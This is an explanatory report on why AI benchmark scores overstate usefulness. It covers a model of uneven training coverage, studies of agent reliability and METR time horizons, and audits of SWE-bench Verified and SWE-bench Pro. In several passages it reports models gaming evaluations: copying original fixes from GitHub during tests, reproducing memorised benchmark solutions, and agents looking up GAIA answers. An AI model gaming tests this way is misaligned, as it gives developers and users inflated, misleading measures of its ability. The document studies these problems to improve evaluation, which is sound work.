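Uneven coverage can produce surprising failures even in a system that draws the best possible conclusions from what it has learned. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans shows this with a mathematical model that arranges tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points on the line and has to estimate between them.

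Gans compares the line to a bridge of planks laid across pylons, where longer planks sag more. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A random point on the bridge is more likely to fall on a long span because long spans take up more room.

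For the full model, Gans assumes that the correct answer follows a random path called Brownian motion. The difference between the answers to two tasks is random, with a variance equal to the distance between them, so a known answer is less informative about tasks further away. The AI's best estimate between two known points is a straight line joining their answers. In a gap of length X, at distance d from the left end, the expected squared error of that estimate is

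error = d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at both ends and reaches X/4 in the middle. Over the whole gap, d averages X/2 and d² averages X²/3, so the error averages (X × X/2 − X²/3) / X = X/6.

The known points fall at random with density λ, meaning λ points per unit of distance on average. The average gap is then 1/λ long. Averaging over gaps and counting each gap once gives a mean error of

(1/λ) / 6 = 1/(6λ)

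A user's task falls at a random place on the line. From there the next known point to the right is 1/λ away on average, and so is the next one to the left, because points that fall independently give no information about each other. The gap around the task therefore averages 2/λ, and the user's mean error is

(2/λ) / 6 = 1/(3λ)

This is exactly twice the figure for the average gap. The factor of two holds for randomly scattered points. In general, the ratio is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The ratio is 1 for evenly spaced points and 1.36 for the bridge.

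Gans applies the result to benchmarks by supposing that a benchmark has roughly one item per gap, so it shows an error of 1/(6λ) while users experience 1/(3λ). An organisation that relied on the benchmark could adopt a system that leaves its workers worse off. But evaluators don't know where the gaps are, so they can't sample one item from each. Gans notes that a benchmark that drew tasks evenly from the whole line would show users' true error. The doubling follows from his sampling assumption, and nobody has measured it in a real benchmark.

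#### Why more training leaves the unevenness

Gans represents scaling as an increase in λ. Additional points can only shorten the gap around a task, so the expected error falls or stays the same everywhere, and doubling λ halves the average error. But the proportions between gaps do not change. If the bridge had twice as many pylons, its spans would be 1 and 4 metres, and 80% of a walk across it would still be on the long ones. With random points, gaps more than three times the average length make up about 5% of gaps but contain about 20% of tasks, whatever the value of λ.

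Whether users still encounter failures depends on how much error they tolerate. The table applies Gans's formulas to a user who finds the AI worth using only if its expected squared error is no more than 1.

| Density of points | Average gap | Average error for a user | Tasks in gaps over three times the average | Tasks with error above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 20% | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 20% | 4% |
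| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 20% | 0.1% |

The relative unevenness stays the same, but unacceptable errors become rarer much faster than the average error shrinks. On these assumptions, scaling would almost eliminate failures at a fixed standard. Gans's result explains persistent failures only if people give the system work in which smaller errors matter, or if training coverage stays sparse in some areas of work while it improves in others. He mentions the second possibility as an extension of the model.

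Providers can also change where the points go. Spacing the same number of points evenly would reduce CV to zero and halve the average error, the same reduction in error as doubling the number of points. Gans calls this regularity. In practice, it means finding clusters of failures and collecting data for them, or giving rare but important fields more weight in training. He shows that as density rises, filling the remaining holes becomes more valuable relative to adding typical points. He also expects holes to cost progressively more to fill after the obvious ones are gone.

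Users also can't see where the known points are. A user who has to rely on the AI for everything or nothing should adopt it only if their tolerance is at least 1/(3λ). A user who could see the expected error on each task would benefit even below that threshold, by using the AI only near known points. Karpathy similarly told the founders that models come without a manual and that users have to explore where they work.

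Gans's model can't settle the dispute with Sutskever, because it assumes how well knowledge of one point applies to others. The AI in the model makes the best possible estimate, so none of its errors come from poor learning. But if the correct answers varied twice as much over the same distance, the average error would double, as it would if half the points were removed. A system that learned less from each point could therefore have the same average error as a better learner with fewer points. As with the gap formula in the previous section, a score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

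### Reweighting scores by a user's own tasks

A later version of the paper, the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), drops the suggestion that users generally do worse than benchmarks indicate. Gans finds that losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. An organisation with the opposite mix would do better than the benchmark suggests.

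He recommends that providers report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can reweight the results to match its own work. Suppose a system gets 95% of programming tasks and 60% of customer letters right, and a benchmark is 80% programming and 20% letters. The system scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. A firm whose work is 30% programming and 70% letters should expect 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5% from the same system, and a software company whose work is 95% programming and 5% letters should expect about 93%.

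The calculation requires an organisation to know its own mix of tasks, and Gans considers when it is worth auditing that mix before committing to a system. The calculation also assumes that the letters in the benchmark resemble the firm's letters. If the system handles routine complaints well and disputed refunds badly, a single score for letters hides that difference, just as an overall score hides differences between types of task. Finer categories help until each contains too few test items to give a dependable score.

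### Rare cases and the hope of transfer

The main objection to fixing models by widening their training coverage is that ordinary work contains too many rare cases. In an invented example, work consists of a million kinds of task, with the second most common arising half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Training environments for the 1,000 most common kinds would cover about 52% of the tasks people meet. Ten thousand environments would cover 68%, and 100,000 would cover 84%, so each further 16 percentage points takes ten times as many environments. Even with 100,000 environments, a job made up of ten randomly drawn tasks would include at least one uncovered task more than four times in five.

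Many rare cases are also hard to anticipate. While building MenuGen, an app that illustrates restaurant menus, Karpathy found that his coding agent had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address. A customer who logged in with one address and paid with another would not have received the credits they bought. A training environment could test for this mistake once somebody had thought of it, but the next app would have different ones. Practice would also not supply the unwritten, local information that Toner says many jobs depend on, which is one reason she expects unevenness to last.

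Supporters of broader training can reply that developers don't need to cover every case, because training on enough variety may produce transfer to the rest. Pretraining is their best precedent. Karpathy told the founders that a model trained on the internet implicitly has to work on all the tasks found there, and that with enough tasks it becomes something like a computer that people program with instructions. Nobody built a separate training set for each request people now make. Reinforcement learning across enough different environments might have a similar effect, because methods such as checking a result or asking for a missing fact would earn rewards in nearly all of them.

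The precedent is encouraging, but the internet was already varied, whereas developers have to build and grade each environment and may keep building the kinds that are easy to grade. A thousand coding environments could add less variety than ten drawn from different occupations. Accepting the reply also means giving up part of the original explanation. If broad practice teaches methods that work on unpractised tasks, then much of a model's ability comes from generalization, and the remaining disagreement with Sutskever is over whether current training can produce that generalization from a range of environments that developers can feasibly build.

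### What uneven coverage predicts

If uneven training coverage explains these gaps, a model's results should depend more on what it was trained on than on how hard people find the tasks. A model should perform differently on two tasks that people find equally easy if its training covered only one, and targeted training should quickly fix a known weakness. As a small example, Karpathy believes developers have since patched the question of how many letters "r" are in "strawberry". A fair test of that fix would ask about other words and letters, because a model could learn the one answer without learning to count.

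Outsiders rarely know what data a laboratory trained its models on, so this explanation is easy to misuse. Someone can attribute any failure to the task being missing from the training data, and any success to its being included. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers have to measure how much a model trained on a task separately from how well it performs, either by studying models whose training data is public or by training models themselves.

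Varying the breadth of training could distinguish this account from Sutskever's. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, and then test both on kinds that neither had practised. If variety produces transfer, the second copy should do clearly better, and its advantage should grow as the range of training widens. If both copies improve only on what they practised, developers will still have to fill gaps one task at a time. Adding a single environment for tax returns would not distinguish the two accounts, because under either account, the model might barely improve at insurance claims.

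Gaps in coverage should also make an AI fail consistently on the same tasks. In Gans's model, the AI always gives the same estimate for the same task, so a user who repeats a question in the middle of a wide gap gets the same poor answer. Uneven coverage is a much less natural explanation for an AI that answers a question correctly nine times and incorrectly the tenth.

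## The explanation that benchmarks leave reliability unmeasured

A third explanation of the gap between scores and usefulness is that benchmarks measure average accuracy but not reliability. An AI that answers a question correctly nine times and incorrectly the tenth can score 90% on a benchmark. Models with the same average can differ greatly in how consistently they repeat a success and in which tasks they get wrong, so part of the gap may be explainable without a theory of how models learn.

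### Success on one attempt and on every attempt

Let p be a model's chance of completing a particular task in one attempt, and suppose that repeated attempts are independent. Averaging over all the tasks in a benchmark gives three figures:

pass@1 = average of p

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵏ

The usual headline score is pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k.

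Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 0.90 | 1.00 (rounded) | 0.43 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the others | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A benchmark that reports only pass@1 ranks the two models equal. Which one is more useful depends on whether anyone can check the result. If a program can test each attempt, as is often possible with software, the erratic model will almost certainly produce a correct answer within eight tries. If nobody checks, the steady model is safer, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. With a pass@1 of 0.90, pass^8 can range from 0.43 to 0.90 depending on how the failures are spread over the tasks, and these two models are the extremes.

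Small error rates also add up within a single long job. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 82% (0.99²⁰) of 20-step jobs, if every step must be right and errors are independent. At 95% per step, it finishes only 36%. To finish 90%, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

Real jobs seldom fit these assumptions exactly. A model that noticed and repaired half of its errors would raise its success rate per step from 95% to 97.5% and finish 60% of jobs instead of 36%. Errors may also cluster, and if they all fell in the same few jobs, the rest would succeed. The arithmetic therefore shows how a model with a good average could do badly on long jobs, but measuring how badly requires running the same tasks many times.

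### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University measured the reliability of agents. Agents are models whose harness lets them take actions such as searching the web or issuing a refund. The group took its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and divided it into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

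| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right (discrimination), and a combined measure, the Brier score |
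| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, both from early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench). From GAIA, they used the 165 questions in the validation set, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

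The researchers ran each task five times. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every instruction, made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero to reduce the randomness in its choice of words. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware, so an agent might vary more in ordinary use.

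The researchers calculate outcome consistency on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all of them, 0.36 if it succeeds on four and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. It also scores 1 if it fails all five, because it is consistently wrong. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents often failed a task that they had solved on another run. They were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more.

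Most agents still performed well when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the tasks hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search. In τ-bench, the small set of permitted actions limits the effect of a misreading. Recent models were also better calibrated than earlier ones, but not consistently better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong. A model may accurately estimate that it gets about 70% of tasks right and still be unable to identify which ones the user should check.

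Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

### How far the result depends on the metrics

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers measure predictability with the Brier score. They report safety separately so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster. The scores of three of the 15 agents on the leaderboard, including the least and most accurate, show how the parts combine.

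| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Consistency overall | Robustness | Predictability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Accuracy rises by 63 points from the least accurate agent to the most accurate, while reliability rises by 0.16. But robustness was already 0.92 for the least accurate agent, so it had little room to rise. Without robustness, the reliability score would rise from 0.58 to 0.79, a sizable increase. Without predictability instead, it would rise only from 0.82 to 0.87. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on which measures are averaged.

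The claim that the metrics are independent of accuracy is also only partly right. If an agent always says it is 90% confident, raising its accuracy from 50% to 80% raises its predictability on the Brier score from 0.59 to 0.83, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy, since an agent with 80% accuracy cannot score below 0.36 on it, while one with 50% accuracy can score zero. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92, and reliability is about 0.026 higher for every 10 percentage points of accuracy.

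The improvement in consistency remains after adjusting for this. At any given accuracy, inconsistency is greatest when an agent has the same chance of success on every task. The four most accurate agents show roughly 20% to 29% of that maximum, compared with 27% to 45% for the other eleven. The most accurate agents thus seem somewhat more consistent than their accuracy alone would make them.

Reliability still lags behind accuracy after these checks. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one, but its shortfall from perfect reliability is about half as large. However, the "small improvements" in reliability look small partly because of the scale.

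The researchers have since corrected a mistake in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. The formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, well below the corrected range. For the final version, they also blocked several ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers. Their main conclusion held. They write in the post that they had settled on the list of metrics before running the experiments, so they are unlikely to have picked metrics to suit the result.

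The same post concedes that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Extended in a straight line, the trend measured at the time would reach perfect reliability in three years. The post calls this doubtful, because going from 99% to 99.9% will probably be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. It also accepts that very high accuracy would make separate reliability measures unnecessary, but argues that high-stakes unsupervised work would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. Neither benchmark can test for accuracy that high. With 26 tasks and five runs each, τ-bench yields 130 attempts per agent, and an agent that fails once in a thousand attempts would usually complete all of them without an error.

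### Time horizons at two success rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes results at more than one success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

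METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success can be far apart. For GPT-5, they were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to LessWrong posts in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For OpenAI's earlier o3, they were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes.

These pairs can test the compounding argument. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. The 50% horizon is (ln 2)/λ = 0.693/λ and the 80% horizon is (ln 1.25)/λ = 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.223/0.693 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate.

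| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 min | 63 min | 0.07 | 280 min |

All three ratios are below 0.32. Given how well the models do on long tasks, they fail on more short ones than a constant failure rate implies. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. According to METR, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. METR normally does six runs per task. If every minute carried the same risk of failure, all these tasks would have a success rate between about 40% and 63%, and all six runs would agree on only 3% to 7% of them, whereas GPT-5's runs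 agreed on about two-thirds.

Compounding random errors therefore describe GPT-5's performance on these tasks poorly. Much of the unevenness is between tasks, as the coverage explanation predicts. The finding also affects how to read an 80% horizon, which is a pass@1 for shorter tasks and not a measure of repeatability. A model that always completed 80% of tasks of that length and always failed the rest would have the same horizon as one that completed each task four times in five.

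The direction of these ratios is more reliable than their exact values. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for a model rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 both fall in that range, where a slight change in success rate could move the horizon by many minutes. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is outside that range, but its 50% horizon is very uncertain. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the revised figure for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval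 from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those take people. METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The human times are another source of error. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's trend is more robust than any single horizon.

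METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. This expectation is an extrapolation to the success rates that matter most for unsupervised work.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. It is also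 harder to apply pass^k to repeated attempts at such work, because someone must decide whether each attempt succeeded.

### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach inconsistency through the errors themselves. Their study, from a research fellowship at Anthropic, asks whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They use a standard decomposition from statistics:

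error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely individual results spread around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

On a pass/fail task, a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If the chance of success is p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. The model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a variance of 0.09 and an error of 0.10, so its incoherence is 0.9. The model that always fails the same tenth of tasks has an incoherence of 0. Taking the majority answer of three attempts would raise the first model's score from 90% to 97% but leave the second model's at 90%.

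Incoherence measures the make-up of a model's errors, not their number, so high incoherence does not imply poor performance. If the first model's success rate had been 10% instead of 90%, its incoherence would have been only 0.1, although it would have failed nine times as often.

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This share was smaller for larger models on easy tasks, but on hard tasks size did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimization procedure step by step. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue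 it consistently.

Incoherence rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than its own median on a problem, but errors became slightly more coherent when the researchers deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget. Long reasoning may therefore often be a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to keep going.

The result for long tasks can be reconciled with METR's finding that GPT-5 fails the same third of tasks every time, because the two groups measure different things. A pass/fail score treats six failures as identical even if the model made a different mistake on each run, whereas multiple-choice answers show whether it kept choosing the same wrong option. GPT-5 could therefore fail a task on every run but in quite unpredictable ways. Whether it will fail matters more to a user deciding whether to delegate the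 task, while how it will fail matters more to one worried about what a failed agent might do to a database.

### What repeated attempts cannot explain

These measurements describe inconsistency but not its cause. Much of it comes directly from choosing words at random, and rounding differences can have the same effect at zero temperature. But a rounding difference can change the outcome only if the model gave almost equal probability to a continuation that leads to a right answer and one that leads to a wrong answer. Why the probabilities were so close depends on what the model learned. Sutskever could reply that models learn their subjects too shallowly to favor one answer strongly, and a supporter of the coverage explanation could reply that the task lies at the edge of what training included.

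A success rate also doesn't explain why a model fails on some tasks and not others. A model that averages 90% may have missed the hardest tenth of the questions, or it may have missed some of the easiest, such as the question about steaming mugs that Kelly and colleagues describe. Repeating benchmark tasks also doesn't change the mix of tasks, so a model could have an excellent pass^k and still disappoint an organization whose work, as in Gans's analysis, consists mostly of tasks the model handles badly.

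METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how much of the failure comes from inconsistency. If the model succeeds half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, it fails on half of all attempts. A third of those failures come from tasks that it sometimes completes. The other two-thirds come from tasks that it fails on every run, and averaging over more attempts would not reduce them. The share due to inconsistency will differ for other models and for easier work, where tasks that the model always fails should be rarer. A benchmark could report this share by running every task several times and publishing the results for each task instead of one average.

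## Whether scores hold up on new and corrected tests

Repeating a benchmark's tasks shows how consistent a model is, but not whether its score was fair. A score can mislead in three ways. The model may have learned the benchmark's questions or answers in training (contamination). It may have been trained on other tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's. Or the benchmark may be faulty, with unclear questions or graders that reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

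Sutskever's explanation concerns only practice on similar tasks. Suppose a model has practised on thousands of tax returns and scores 90% on a benchmark of tax returns. If its training data contained none of the benchmark's returns, the score is a fair estimate of how well it will handle another tax return. The score would mislead only people who take it as a measure of accounting skill in general. If the model had memorized the benchmark's answers, the score would be too high even for tax returns. A faulty grader could make the score too high or too low.

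Researchers look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. A large drop on the new questions suggests that the model had memorized some of the public ones, provided that the new ones are no harder, which researchers can check by giving both sets to people. Scores that hold up are good evidence against contamination but little evidence for or against Sutskever's claim, because a model that had practised thousands of tax returns would do just as well on newly written ones. Testing that claim requires new tasks that differ from the practised ones in more than their details.

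### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard test of AI models' programming ability. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the project's programmers fixed it. A program then runs hidden tests on the model's version, some of which fail unless the problem is fixed.

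OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

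The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 had trouble with. Still, 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, well above the 5–10% error rate that the research organization Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If nobody could fairly solve those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement would not have existed.

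The selection also made OpenAI less likely to find tests that accept wrong code. Such tests produce passes rather than failures, so most of them would be among the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit.

OpenAI also showed that models had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and of the original programmers' fix when given only the problem's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word.

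A model that can recite a simple fix might also have been able to write it unaided, so these examples don't show how much contamination raised the scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are a better guide. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so remembering their solutions could have raised GPT-5.2's score by up to about six points, while other defective tests lowered it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks and had shown fewer signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined task instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, with five assigned to each task, identified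 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

Some of the broken tasks had tests so incomplete that unfinished work could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the label engineers chose most often, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best models had scored 80.3%, which is more than the combined share of sound and incompletely tested tasks, whether the engineers' or the agents' figures are used. The models must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests required unstated details or whose instructions were misleading, either by guessing correctly or by reproducing the original fix from memory.

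Both audits came from an AI developer, and a developer benefits if it can blame its models' failures on the test. But the evidence of contamination went against OpenAI's interest because it implicated its own GPT-5.2. At least one outsider also found similar faults. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

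### Scores on the corrected benchmark

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI and Reflection AI, corrected SWE-bench Pro in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. To check a reworded task, they had an engineer who had not seen the original solve it from the new text alone, and they kept the wording only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

Of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks, 403 had a defect of a kind that makes correct solutions fail, and 56 had one that makes the task too easy. But more than half of the 403 repairs and removals involved only changes to grading files, and some of those may have affected few results.

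Copying was a bigger source of inflated scores. The tasks come from public projects, so the original fixes are on the internet. One frontier model with internet access copied fixes word for word from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Copying on the other 114 may have raised the model's score by up to 15.6 percentage points, although it might have failed a few of those on a second run anyway. Dan and colleagues cite a similar correction, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. This copying happens during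 the test, so it is a fault in the test's design and not evidence about training.

With the tasks corrected and internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them (95% confidence interval 98.4–99.8%), GPT-6 Astra 96.9% (95.2–98.0%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9% (92.9–96.3%). The weakest of the 11 systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2% (84.4–89.6%). Scores varied much more widely on a harder subset of 51 tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%.

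Leading models can therefore solve nearly all of these tasks when they have complete instructions and can't look up the answer. But the tasks are still public, so the models may remember some of the fixes. Dan and colleagues also found some of the faults by examining the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Repairing or discarding tasks that had wrongly failed those two may have favoured them over models whose failures nobody examined.

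Before the correction, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If Sutskever's explanation is right, scores should rise like this once a new test becomes prominent, but rapid general progress would also produce such a rise. The corrected scores make it unlikely that copying and lax grading caused all of it. They can't show how much came from practice on similar tasks and how much from broader ability, because the corrected tasks are all still of the familiar kind.

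### New and modified questions

The best-known new tests date from 2024 and use school arithmetic. Researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand problems meant to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. The Apple study that added the undersized kiwis also created GSM-Symbolic by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Scores generally fell, though only slightly for the best models.

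A comparison on models from 2026 uses MaxxBench, a set of programming tasks that Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the solutions and tests to match. DeepSWE's original problems are harder to diagnose than SWE-bench's and take more code to solve, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated the MaxxBench comparison on two models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*.

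| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 82% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 81% |

Each model made four attempts at every original task and two at every modified one. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on each drop is between 8 and 13 points, depending on how often attempts at the same task give the same result. The drops are probably real, but in the least favourable case their true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 25 points. Some of the modified tasks may also be harder than the originals. Testing programmers on both versions would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

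If the two versions are equally hard, the drop could come from either contamination or practice on similar tasks. A model that remembers the original solution may repeat it where it no longer applies, and one trained on very similar tasks may have learned habits that don't work on the changed version.

There is separate evidence of contamination for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for agents. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Its answers to this request included apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. During ordinary attempts, such rules appeared on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for Kimi K3.

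An automatic judge did the counting, and a capable model can guess some rules from common practice, such as how high a soprano usually sings. But guessing is a poor explanation for the large increase between versions. It also doesn't explain a result from the earlier study that Qin and colleagues were repeating. After Schaeffer and Räuker, who ran that study, edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

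### Leaked questions in pretraining

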